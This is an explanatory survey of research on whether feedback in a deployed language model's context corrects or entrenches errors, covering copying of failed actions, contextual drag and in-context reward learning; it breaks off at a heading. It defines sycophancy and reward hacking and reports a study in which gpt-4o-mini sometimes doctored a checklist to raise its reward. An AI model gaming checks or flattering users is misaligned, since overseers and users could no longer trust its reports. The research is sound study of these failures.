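# Does feedback during deployment correct or entrench a language model's misbehaviour?

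## How can a model with fixed weights learn from feedback after deployment?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given an input, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and software samples from those probabilities to build an answer. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training, and on its context, which is everything in the input at that moment, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents and the results of earlier actions. Developers normally freeze the weights when they release a model, so users' messages don't change them. But the context changes constantly, and the same weights can produce very different behaviour in different contexts.

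A deployed model with fixed weights can still improve or get worse through what enters its context. If an assistant writes faulty code and the error message is added to its context, its next attempt may avoid the fault. It may also repeat the fault, because the faulty code is in the context too. Updating the weights on user feedback is a different process. It changes what *Learning, Fast and Slow* calls the "slow" weights, rather than the "fast" weights in the context.

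### The loop

A model on its own cannot run a program or keep a file. The software around it does that, and engineers call this software the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists what a harness decides, including what the model sees, which tools it may use, where to keep records and how to report results back. The basic cycle runs as follows:

1. The harness builds an input from the instructions, the task and the history, which is the record of earlier actions and feedback.
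2. The model produces an output, either a reply or a request to use a tool.
3. The harness delivers the reply or runs the tool, and the user or the environment responds.
4. The harness writes both the action and the response into the history.
5. The model acts again, now with a longer input.

The history is rarely a complete transcript. The harness that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes checks the length of the context at the end of each cycle and condenses the context if it exceeds a threshold. Other harnesses keep only a few recent notes. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the ideal context contains everything useful and nothing irrelevant or misleading. A failed attempt is hard to judge by that standard because it can be both useful and misleading.

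*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of the loop working. An agent in a text-based simulated house has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. On its first attempt, it picks up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stands, but then goes to desk 2, twice tries to use a lamp that is not there, and fails. The model then writes a note that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first. The harness resets the room and adds the note to the next input, and the second attempt succeeds with the same weights.

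This is in-context learning: a change in behaviour caused by what is in the model's input, with no change to its weights. (A simpler case is a prompt with a few English words and their French translations, after which the model translates the next word in the list.) Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, write the version with feedback like this. Let $\tau_i$ be the model's $i$-th attempt and $r_i$ the reward it received. Before attempt $t$ the history is

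$$C_t = \big((\tau_1, r_1), (\tau_2, r_2), \dots, (\tau_{t-1}, r_{t-1})\big)$$

and the model draws its next attempt from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, C_t)$, where $q$ is the task and $\theta$ the weights. The weights carry no index $t$. Anything the model learns from one attempt to the next has to come through $C_t$.

Researchers call it in-context reinforcement learning when a model sees a reward for each attempt and tries to increase that reward over repeated attempts. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this learning as happening in the forward pass, the ordinary computation that turns an input into an output. Unlike conventional reinforcement learning, a frozen language model has no update rule built to make rewarded actions more likely. Its response to rewards depends on the tendencies training gave it for continuing text that contains scores,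 so improvement isn't guaranteed.

### Turns, episodes and sessions

The shortest feedback loop takes place within a single conversation. For example, a user asks for a paragraph of exactly 120 words, finds that the draft has 134, and asks again. The task stays the same, and each answer revises the previous one.

On a longer scale, the model makes repeated attempts, or episodes, within one context. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), the environment resets after each episode but its rules stay the same, and the agent keeps the full transcript of all earlier episodes. Online learning theory covers a similar situation and measures a learner's performance by its regret, which is its total loss minus the loss from always taking the single action that turned out best overall.

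The longest timescale spans separate sessions. The context disappears when a session ends, but the harness can save transcripts, summaries or rules to a store and retrieve them for later tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) studies agents of this kind. Some agents, called self-evolving agents, also use this material to rewrite their own instructions or tools. A bad lesson saved to a shared store can outlast the conversation it came from and reach other users months later, on tasks that only look similar.

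### What comes back, and what can go wrong

Some kinds of feedback give a model more information than others. An error message usually identifies a fault and often its location. A test result shows whether the output passed a check. Numerical rewards show which attempts scored higher, but not why. A written critique can include a specific suggested change, and a user's approval shows that the user was pleased.

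Feedback can help a model much more when it includes the correct actions than when it is only a verdict of right or wrong. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) ran the model Mistral Large four times on each of 97 simulated bank customer-service tasks. It succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without memory, 10.3% when it could save lessons after receiving a bare verdict, and 17.0% when it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The researchers work for the company whose memory product they tested, and they ran the full set of attempts only once per condition. The design is sound in one respect, because all conditions had about the same success rate on the first attempt and the agent without memory stayed near that rate.

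The verdict in that benchmark was accurate, but in ordinary use the model observes a proxy signal, which is a score, test result or approval that stands in for what the designer or user wants. A broken program can pass its tests, and people can approve of an answer that wrongly tells them they are right.

The misbehaviour discussed here takes five forms. Systematic bias is error that leans in one direction, such as preferring the first option in a list. Repeated error means taking the same wrong action after it has already failed. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user when evidence or good judgement does not warrant it. Reward hacking means raising the proxy signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure, such as by marking tasks complete when nobody has done them. Rule-breaking means violating a stated rule, such as an instruction never to promise a refund above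 a certain sum.

An accurate error message discourages a model from repeating an error. Praise from a user can make the model more sycophantic, and a flawed score encourages reward hacking almost by definition. So a strong response to feedback helps with some of these problems and worsens others.

### Measuring correction and entrenchment

Let $b(t)$ be the rate of some misbehaviour at episode $t$, the share of attempts in which it occurs. Let $b_0(t)$ be the rate when the same model, with the same weights, faces the same tasks without the history. The effect of the history is then

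$$h(t) = b(t) - b_0(t).$$

Feedback corrects misbehaviour when it reduces the misbehaviour and the reduction lasts on new tasks after feedback stops. This requires $h(t)$ to be negative and to stay negative on those tasks. Misbehaviour is entrenched when the history increases it ($h(t)$ above zero), or when it persists after many episodes of feedback that clearly opposed it ($h(t)$ near zero).

A model with fixed weights can stay corrected only while the history, or a memory made from it, remains in its input. If someone deletes both, the model returns to its original behaviour. The test of whether a correction lasts is therefore to leave the history in place, stop giving new feedback, and change the tasks.

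A fall in $b(t)$ alone can mislead, as the invented figures below illustrate. Each row describes an agent that breaks a refund rule in 40% of attempts at episode 1 and in 10% at episode 10. Without any history, each agent would break the rule on 40% of the new tasks in the last column.

| What happened | $b(1)$ | $b(10)$ | $b_0(10)$: same tasks, no history | New tasks, history kept, no new feedback |
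|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learned a lasting lesson | 40% | 10% | 40% | 12% |
| The agent complied only while a reviewer kept commenting | 40% | 10% | 40% | 39% |
| The tasks became easier | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| The tasks became easier and the history did harm | 40% | 10% | 4% | 55% |

Only the top row is a case of correction, although $b(t)$ follows the same encouraging curve in all four cases. In the bottom row, the history more than doubles the rate at episode 10, but this increase doesn't show in $b(t)$ because the tasks are easy.

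Tasks can drift like this without anyone planning it, because users react to the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example of two email-writing models. Both give usable answers to 90% of routine requests, but one writes excellent answers more often, so its users start bringing harder requests. In the second round, that model receives 10 routine and 80 difficult requests, while its rival receives 80 routine and 10 difficult. Its success rate drops to 72.2% against the rival's 83.3%, even though it is at least as good on both types of request. A model can also raise its average by steering people towards easy follow-up questions. Li separates a performance effect, measured on a fixed set of prompts, from a composition effect, caused by the change in prompts. Comparing $b(t)$ with $b_0(t)$ on identical tasks removes the composition effect.

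A subtler problem is that a history contains more than feedback. Kwon and colleagues had the model Qwen-3.5-9B attempt programming problems 50 times each, with earlier attempts and their scores in the context. The model did better than it did in independent attempts without a history, but the scores contributed little to the improvement. It still did much better than without a history when the scores were inverted, so that good attempts had bad marks, and deleting the scores also changed little. To attribute an improvement to feedback, a study therefore needs a third condition that keeps the earlier attempts in the context but removes the feedback.

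Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, cut more finely. They took runs in which a model revising a text to an exact length had begun repeating earlier drafts. They kept the current draft and the latest feedback, and deleted only the older exchanges. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the share of runs that escaped the repetition at the next step by 42.2 percentage points. So the older dialogue was holding the model in place, which is entrenchment on a small scale. (Final success rose by only 10.8 points, so escape was not the whole problem.)

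A comparison that tests whether memory carries a change in behaviour also has to remove that memory. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a pilot in which researchers edited an agent's description of itself, let it accumulate 50 items of memory, and then restored the original description. The earlier behaviour did not return. The memories may have carried the change forward, or any alteration to the input might have shifted the answers as much. The pilot could not distinguish between these explanations because it had no condition that both restored the description and cleared the memory. The second explanation is plausible, since Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found that some models became more sycophantic even when the added context was synthetic rather than from a real user.

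Comparing a model's attempts with and without access to its history can also expose behaviour that independent attempts may not reveal. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, gave gpt-4o-mini a task in which it could earn a high reward only by doctoring a checklist. It never did so in 10,000 independent attempts, but it did in 2% of runs when it could see its earlier attempts and rewards and reflect on them.

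### The hope of 2023

The idea that feedback in the context makes agents better owes much to two methods from March 2023. In the first, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it, for up to four rounds. Every earlier draft and critique stays in the prompt so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes. *Self-Refine* reports an average gain of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks, though several of the scores were preferences of human or model judges. Specific critiques helped more than generic ones. On a task of reversing the sentiment of a review, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific critiques, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none. Mathematics showed almost no gain because the model missed its own errors, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of its solutions was that everything looked good.

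Reflexion, the method used in the mug and lamp example, adds a separate evaluator. One model acts, the evaluator scores the attempt, and another model call turns the score into a written lesson. The harness keeps the last one to three lessons. In the simulated house, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts, while an agent that retried without notes stopped improving after six or seven rounds. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, accuracy rose from 80% to 91%.

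Reflexion did not always help. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, it scored 77.1%, against 80.1% for plain GPT-4. The model wrote its own tests, and 16.3% of the programs that passed them were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. On 50 hard Rust problems, the researchers kept the tests but removed the written reflection, and accuracy stayed at 60%, the same as the unaided model's. The tests caught errors, but the model's revisions did not address them. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds without progress and blamed a lack of varied exploration. The lesson about the lamp is true of only one room. These cases suggest that feedback corrects a model only if the signal ranks behaviours correctly and the model follows the signal, tries alternatives, and applies each lesson only where it holds.

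Within months, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) criticised earlier studies, including Reflexion, for using the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. This prevents right answers from being revised into wrong ones, but a deployed model has no such protection. When the models had to decide for themselves whether to keep an answer, accuracy fell for every model on every reasoning benchmark tested.

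Wang and colleagues tested Reflexion in 2026 with three newer models on household, shopping and science tasks, scoring it on tasks that had not been used to build its memory. It beat a memoryless agent in all nine combinations of model and task type. With Gemma-4-31B-it, success rose from 72.7% to 98.0% on the household tasks, but only from 44.2% to 44.5% on the science tasks, a difference well within the noise. These results are evidence that lessons can carry over to new tasks. The original experiments could not show this because they repeated attempts at the same task. However, the new results concern only competence, and an agent can finish more tasks while still flattering its users or gaming its tests as often as before.

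## Does a record of a failed attempt make the model less likely to repeat it?

A record of a single failed tool call could make a language model either less or more likely to repeat it. The record contains an accurate error message, which ought to make a repeat less likely. But it also contains the exact text of the call, and language models tend to reproduce text that already appears in their input.

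### Corrective gain

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, proposes a way to measure the net effect. Let $C$ be the context before the attempt, $a$ the action that fails and $o$ the failure message. The corrective gain of the record is

$$G = \log p(a \mid C) - \log p(a \mid C, a, o).$$

Both terms refer to the same string, before and after the harness records the failure. A positive $G$ means the failed action has become less likely, which is the purpose of recording it, and a negative $G$ means it has become more likely. $G$ is measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, so a gain of −1 nat means the probability rose by a factor of about 2.7. Long actions have larger totals because they contain more tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time, so Gumaan also reports the gain per token.

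The gain splits into two parts. Suppose the harness had answered the same action with a neutral message $o_0$, such as "Move received". Adding and subtracting the log-probability of $a$ in that case gives

$$-G = \underbrace{\log p(a \mid C, a, o_0) - \log p(a \mid C)}_{\text{copying}} + \underbrace{\log p(a \mid C, a, o) - \log p(a \mid C, a, o_0)}_{\text{meaning}}.$$

The copying term is the change in the model's chance of repeating an action when the action's text is in the context but nothing there indicates whether it worked. The meaning term is the further change when the context also shows that the action failed. Feedback corrects the model only if the meaning term is negative and outweighs any copying.

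In an invented example, a model gives a move a probability of 2% before the attempt, 6% after the move and a neutral message, and 5% after the move and a failure message. The copying term is $\ln(0.06/0.02) = 1.10$ and the meaning term is $\ln(0.05/0.06) = -0.18$, so $G = -0.92$. The failure message makes the model less likely to repeat the move than the neutral message does, but the model is still two and a half times as likely to play it as it was before the attempt.

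### Tool calls and program repair

Gumaan first measured the gain in six instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The main setting was a simulated office with twelve tools for things such as files, contacts and calendars. To give every model the same mistakes, Gumaan corrupted correct tool calls, for example by dropping a required argument or writing a date in the wrong format.

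The gain was negative for all six models, averaging −17.38 nats per call, or −1.03 per token. Among four candidate actions, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Copying accounted for 83% of the effect. In the smallest model, SmolLM2-135M, the copying term was 21.69 nats and the meaning term 2.23, so the error message made a repeat slightly more likely. Gumaan suggests this is because an error message has to name the tool and the argument again.

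Program repair with real error messages from the Python interpreter gave a similar gain per token. The meaning term was slightly negative, so the models made some use of the messages, but copying was typically about 61 times as large.

Gumaan found that rewording the error message after a failed tool call had no measurable effect, whether the message was shortened to a category name or expanded to name the argument the model should have used. Repeating the failed text made the model more likely to produce it again. An error message that quoted the call raised the call's log-probability by 0.71 nats, and a second identical failure raised it by 3.33 nats.

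Copying from the context also makes the correct call more likely, because it shares most of its text with the failed one. But the correct call's log-probability rose by only 4.30 nats on average, so its lead over the failed call shrank by about 13 nats.

A negative gain doesn't always produce a repeat, though. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, the models reproduced the failed call on 19% of items. Qwen3-0.6B never did, despite a gain of −21.50 nats. Before the attempt, greedy decoding had produced none of these calls in any model, so the models would not have made these mistakes on their own.

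### Plausible and implausible moves

*Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) repeated the measurement with eight models of the same sizes playing Connect Four, Othello and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The pooled gain was −1.38 nats per token, with copying accounting for 1.34 of the loss and meaning for 0.04. Four models had clearly negative gains, and three had negative estimates that could be chance. The record worked as intended only in Llama-3.2-1B, which had a gain of +0.66. Qwen3-0.6B had a gain of −5.45, which pulled the average down considerably.

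Most of these items again came from correct moves that had been damaged. When Gumaan instead used mistakes that each model was inclined to make, taking the highest-ranked failing move among its top three choices, the gain became positive, at +1.34 nats per token. Greedy decoding would have chosen the failed move on 66% of these items before the record and chose it on 32% after.

The explanation appears to be that once a move is in the transcript, its probability settles near a level that depends little on how likely it was before. Each additional nat of log-probability before the attempt predicted only 0.18 additional nats afterwards. An unlikely move starts below that level and rises towards it, while a likely move starts above it and falls.

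| Probability of the move before the attempt | Greedy decoding plays it before the record | After the full record | After a description without the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Above 30% | 91% | 38% | 60% |

A neutral message flattened the preference almost as much as a failure message did (0.24 versus 0.18). A description of the failure that left out the move preserved most of the preference (0.75), so the text of the move seems to cause the flattening. Gumaan had not planned this analysis, and almost any change of context would weaken the link between earlier and later probabilities somewhat. The comparison between the failure message and the description is better evidence because both report the same failure.

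Plausibility probably also explains why illegal and losing moves gave different results. The referee rejects an illegal move, such as dropping a disc into a full column. A losing move is legal but lets the opponent win at once in Connect Four or makes a Sokoban room unsolvable. The harness then restores the position so that the model can choose again. Illegal moves had a gain of −1.61 nats per token. The estimate for losing moves was −0.39, which is indistinguishable from zero on only 23 positions, and greedy decoding chose them slightly less often after the record (21%) than before it (26%). The models had given losing moves a higher probability to begin with, and when Gumaan held that probability fixed, there was no reliable difference between the two kinds.

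In ordinary use, an agent chose the action that failed, so the action was usually plausible. The game results suggest that a record of such a failure makes the agent less likely to repeat it, but that repetition remains common. The tool-call results may mostly reflect a different danger, that a record introduces a mistake the model would not otherwise have made. That could happen when the history contains another agent's failed attempts or a user's faulty code. Gumaan has not repeated the plausibility analysis on tool calls.

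### Where the copying comes from

Language models learn to copy from their context during pretraining, before they are trained to follow instructions. They develop attention components called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and favour whatever came next there. If induction heads cause models to repeat failed attempts, a model that has only been pretrained should repeat them too.

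Gumaan checked this with five public versions of OLMo 2 1B that differ only in their later training. The base model had a gain of −0.52 nats per token, nearly all from copying. Training on example answers changed the gain little. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, improved it the most, to −0.12, a difference from zero that could be due to chance. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then made almost no difference.

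Preference training worked by reducing copying, not by making the model better at using failure messages. The copying term fell from 0.49 in the base model to −0.23 after DPO. But the meaning term rose from 0.03 to 0.35, so news of the failure now made the failed move more likely than a neutral message did. The result comes from one model family at one size, so it can't show whether DPO itself or its training data removed the copying.

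### Changing how the harness records failures

If the text of a failed action makes the model more likely to repeat it, a harness can change what it records. Gumaan compared several ways of doing this, using greedy decoding throughout. In the tool-call trials, Qwen2.5-0.5B attempted 24 office tasks. In the games, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M played Connect Four and Othello against a random opponent and tried to solve Sokoban rooms.

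| What the harness does after a failure | Tool calls: share of failures that repeat an earlier one | Tool calls: tasks solved | Games: share of failures that repeat an earlier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the action and the message | 31% | 42% | 72% |
| Also instructs the model not to repeat failures | 24% | 58% | 71% |
| Replaces the action with a description | 16% | 33% | 75% |
| Deletes the attempt and retries | 80% | 33% | 94% |
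| Keeps the record but bans the failed text | 8% | 42% | 3% |

Deleting the failed attempt, often called a clean retry, led to the most repetition. With greedy decoding, the same input always produces the same output, so removing the failure restores the input that led to it. Random sampling would add some variation, making a clean retry less likely to repeat the failure. Jiang and colleagues had better results from deleting old exchanges, but they kept the latest draft and feedback, so the input changed. Gumaan concludes that the context after a failure must differ from the context before it, and that the difference must not be the failed action.

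A description such as "the chosen column was already full" satisfies that rule, and it removed about three quarters of the average negative gain in both studies. But in free play, where the models strongly favoured the mistakes they made, the description was no better than the full record.

The instruction not to repeat failures had no reliable effect on repetition in either study. It did raise the number of office tasks solved, but Gumaan could not determine why from 24 tasks.

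The most dependable change was a ban in the decoder, the software that picks each token. When the model has produced all but the last token of a failed string, the ban blocks that last token. This nearly eliminated exact repeats but did not make the models more competent. In the games, 81% of moves were illegal without the ban and 79% with it. In one office task without the ban, the model repeated a faulty file-writing call until it ran out of steps. With the ban, it made the same faulty call but added fragments of the error message as an extra argument.

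### From small models to large ones

Gumaan's measurements show that the text of a failed action can outweigh an accurate report that it failed, but only in small models, so they don't establish whether frontier agents repeat failed calls, or how often. On tool calls, the effect was smaller in the larger model of each family. On a line fitted through all six models, the effect reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan rejects it as a forecast. Gumaan also scored actions immediately after the record, whereas a current agent usually writes out some reasoning first and may notice the problem while doing so.

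Stronger models show some signs of trouble. Gumaan cites XiangqiBench, a 2026 test of frontier models at Chinese chess. Under one set of rules, rejected moves made up a third of all calls in failed trials, though the test didn't isolate a cause. Other experiments on larger models measure accuracy after wrong answers enter the context. This is a less exact measure than corrective gain but closer to what users care about.

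In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed wrong answers in conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then asked for a solution. On 43 spatial reasoning problems, average accuracy fell by 37% when the wrong answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and by 39% when it appeared as the user's suggestion. Nothing in the conversation indicated that the answer was wrong. The experiment therefore resembles a test of copying alone, and does not show how much an error message would have helped.

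Nam and colleagues tested seven smaller open-weight models on hard multiple-choice science questions, inserting randomly chosen wrong options as the models' replies. After the same wrong option had been inserted ten times, it made up at least 75% of each model's errors, compared with about a third if the model had been guessing among the three wrong options. Because the inserted options were random, many were probably answers the model would not have given by itself, as with the implausible moves in Gumaan's games. Accuracy also fell further as the number of wrong replies grew from one to five. A model's accuracy on a question beforehand was only weakly related to its accuracy after the wrong replies.

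### Long tasks and the protection from reasoning

Errors in an agent's history can also build up over a long task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn it saw a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

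Models became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in their earlier turns rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Context length alone could not explain this, because models did much better at the same turn when all their earlier answers were right. The effect persisted in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect after a correct history but got worse as errors accumulated. Asking models to check their answers helped only partly, while removing earlier turns from the context reduced the problem.

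Reasoning before each answer made a large difference. In thinking mode, Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 remained stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to produce successful answers more than likely continuations, or that removing old reasoning from the context let them treat each turn afresh.

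This result would be reassuring for current agents, most of which reason before they act, if it held on harder tasks.

### Drafts that mislead even when marked wrong

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that wrong solutions in the prompt also affect reasoning models. They tested 11 of these models on mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, code and puzzles, with one or two wrong draft solutions in the prompt. The drafts came from strong open-weight models, on problems that those models solved only some of the time. The researchers instructed each tested model to check every draft step by step, judge whether it was correct, and then write a correct solution.

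Most open-weight models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on the competition mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy on two of the four competitions, with no draft and with one wrong draft.

| Model | AIME 2025, no draft | One wrong draft | HMMT 2025, no draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 61.0% | 48.5% |
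| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

On the other two competitions, GPT-5 hardly changed. Each set contained only 10 to 21 problems, and the researchers could afford to test the proprietary models only on mathematics, so the figures for the strongest models are rough. They suggest a much smaller effect than in GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B also got worse when it repeatedly revised its own answers, while taking a majority vote over its independent attempts improved its accuracy.

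Cheng and colleagues then added an explicit, accurate statement that the draft was wrong, as a harness normally would, along with a warning against copying it. Accuracy still dropped substantially on most tasks. In the runs where the model itself judged the draft incorrect, the Nemotron models recovered and sometimes did better than with no draft, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal accuracy. Selecting these runs favours ones that were going well, so GPT-OSS-20B's persistent loss is stronger evidence than the Nemotron models' recovery.

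The wrong drafts seem to have influenced the approach of later solutions more than their wording. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24, and each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations. Cheng and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to the draft's tree than solutions written without it, even when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong. Blocking the decoder from producing the draft's exact text would not prevent this kind of repetition.

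The results may differ from those on the running-total task because of what the models had to read. The Qwen3 models could add up the numbers again without consulting their old answers. Cheng and colleagues required models to work through a flawed argument before writing their own, which gave the flawed argument more opportunity to influence what they wrote. No experiment has compared the two situations directly.

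### Cleaning the context or training the model

Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning up the drafts. In one, the model rewrote the draft before using it. In the other, it first wrote a general strategy without seeing the draft, then kept only the draft's steps that seemed correct and useful. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-OSS-20B scored 47.0% with no draft and 16.9% with a wrong one. Rewriting the wrong draft raised the score to 33.3%, and filtering raised it to 43.7%. Both methods at least double the computation, and both depend on the model's unreliable judgement of what is correct.

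They also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. With a wrong draft in the prompt, its accuracy on AIME 2024 problems rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it achieved without one. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose by only two percentage points. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts, which is a serious drawback for an agent that needs to build on its earlier work.

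Nam and colleagues trained small models on conversations that contained deliberate errors. The models became much better at answering correctly despite a wrong answer in the context, but not reliably better at correcting themselves over successive attempts. Ignoring a wrong answer lets a model use the ability it already has, but if the first attempt failed because the problem was too hard, the second needs a new idea. Earlier answers also narrow the range of ideas that models try, even when those answers are right. When its previous reply was a working program, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the same solution in all 50 attempts on three of five coding problems.

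### How much earlier replies matter in ordinary conversations

Experiments that insert wrong answers into a conversation show the effects such answers can have, but a normal history mixes good, bad and irrelevant replies. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes a common way that bad replies arise. A user explains a task over several messages, the model guesses at the missing details, and the early guess continues to influence its answers after the user has supplied those details.

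Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured the average effect of earlier replies in conversations of this type. They used five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on tasks such as coding, database queries and summaries. After each conversation ended, they replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a 0-to-1 scale across 2,973 conversations. Shorter inputs alone don't explain the gain, because in a smaller sample it was 0.069 with the short replacement and 0.068 when the researchers repeated the word to match the original length.

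The average gain of 0.027 is small compared with the losses in the other experiments, which suggests that most replies do little harm. To find the harmful ones, Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task in one message. They replaced one reply at a time and let the model regenerate everything after it. Most replacements changed nothing, but at least one improved the result in 63.7% of these conversations. That percentage is probably too high, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation and had selected cases that had gone badly, so some would have improved by chance. They also identified the helpful replacements by scoring the final answers, which a harness cannot do during the conversation.

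## When does accurate feedback improve results over repeated attempts, and what limits the gain?

A model that makes several attempts at a problem, with an accurate score after each, usually does better than a model that makes only one. Some of this improvement would happen even if the model ignored the scores, because every extra attempt is another chance to be right.

### More attempts, better selection or a changed policy

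Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.2$ and five attempts, that is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%.

The user benefits only if something picks out the right answer. If a program can check answers, the harness can return one that passes. Otherwise it might take a majority vote, which works when the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If the harness picks at random, the user's chance of getting the right answer stays at 20%.

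Learning would change $p$ itself. A model's policy is its probabilities of taking each action, and a history improves the policy if a later attempt is more likely to succeed than a first attempt would be. In the invented example below, the learning model's chance of success rises by 10 percentage points per attempt, from 20% on the first to 60% on the fifth.

| What the user receives | Chance that it is right |
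|---|---|
| A single attempt | 20% |
| One of five independent attempts, picked at random | 20% |
| The best of five independent attempts, picked by a perfect check | 67% |
| The fifth attempt of the model that learns | 60% |
| The best of the learning model's five attempts, picked by a perfect check | 93% |

Selection without any learning scores higher (67%) than the last answer of a model that learned a great deal (60%). To demonstrate learning, a study therefore has to compare a method with independent attempts under the same selection rule, preferably using the same amount of compute. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) points out that three rounds of Self-Refine take seven model calls, so the fair comparison is a vote over seven independent answers. In models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and Reflexion both did worse than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens.

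### In-context reinforcement learning at its best

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for learning from scores. It uses the basic loop, in which the model answers, the harness adds the answer and its reward to the history, and the model answers again. The reward is a number for the whole answer or for each step, and the prompt includes a short instruction but no written critique. In one version, the instruction alternates between exploration (writing something completely different from every earlier answer) and exploitation (trying to score higher). In the other, the model chooses between them.

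Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 100 problems from the Game of 24, with 50 attempts at each. They also ran GPT-4.1 mini on ScienceWorld, a set of 30 text-based science tasks in which the environment awards up to 100 points for completing subgoals. The table shows the best attempt on each problem, not the last.

| Method | Game of 24: problems solved | ScienceWorld: average points |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 6% | not reported |
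| Best of independent attempts | 49% | 75 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 |
| In-context reinforcement learning, alternating | 90% | 88 |
| In-context reinforcement learning, model chooses | 84% | 87 |

In the Game of 24, the independent attempts had a perfect check, so selection does not explain the gap between 49% and 90%. If every problem had a 6% chance of success per attempt, 50 independent attempts would solve about 95% of them, rather than 49%. The chance must have been close to zero on many problems, where more sampling would have achieved little. The history led the model to solutions that it almost never produced without one.

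Song and colleagues got clearly worse results when they kept the instruction to try something different but removed the rewards, so the instruction alone does not explain the improvement. Results also fell when every reward was zero or when the prompt held only the last three attempts.

The Game of 24 rewards came from GPT-4.1 itself, which rated whether the numbers left after each step could still make 24. The model therefore improved without outside information, on a task where checking is much easier than solving. *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement* (2026) cites earlier work that found this difference in difficulty to be the general condition for iterative improvement.

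In another experiment, GPT-4.1 mini had to reconstruct the abstracts of 30 papers from their titles alone. The papers were published after its training data ended, so it could not have seen the abstracts in training. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that it recovered. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44 and Self-Refine scored 0.45, while in-context reinforcement learning reached 0.59 within 200 attempts. More sampling can't explain a gain achieved with fewer attempts. But the reward doesn't penalise extra words, so longer abstracts may account for part of the gain.

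Kwon and colleagues dispute that such gains come from the rewards. They found that inverting or removing the scores barely mattered across four benchmarks and six models, even when models were prompted to reason about the rewards. Shuffled or corrupted attempts helped as much as real ones. Song and colleagues found that 29% of the attention heads they examined in Qwen3-32B responded to the reward labels, against 5% expected by chance. That doesn't settle the dispute, because Kwon and colleagues agree that models read the reward but find that it has little effect on the answers. The abstracts may be an exception because a title reveals so little about the wording that the score is the main source of information.

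### Letting the harness act on the reward

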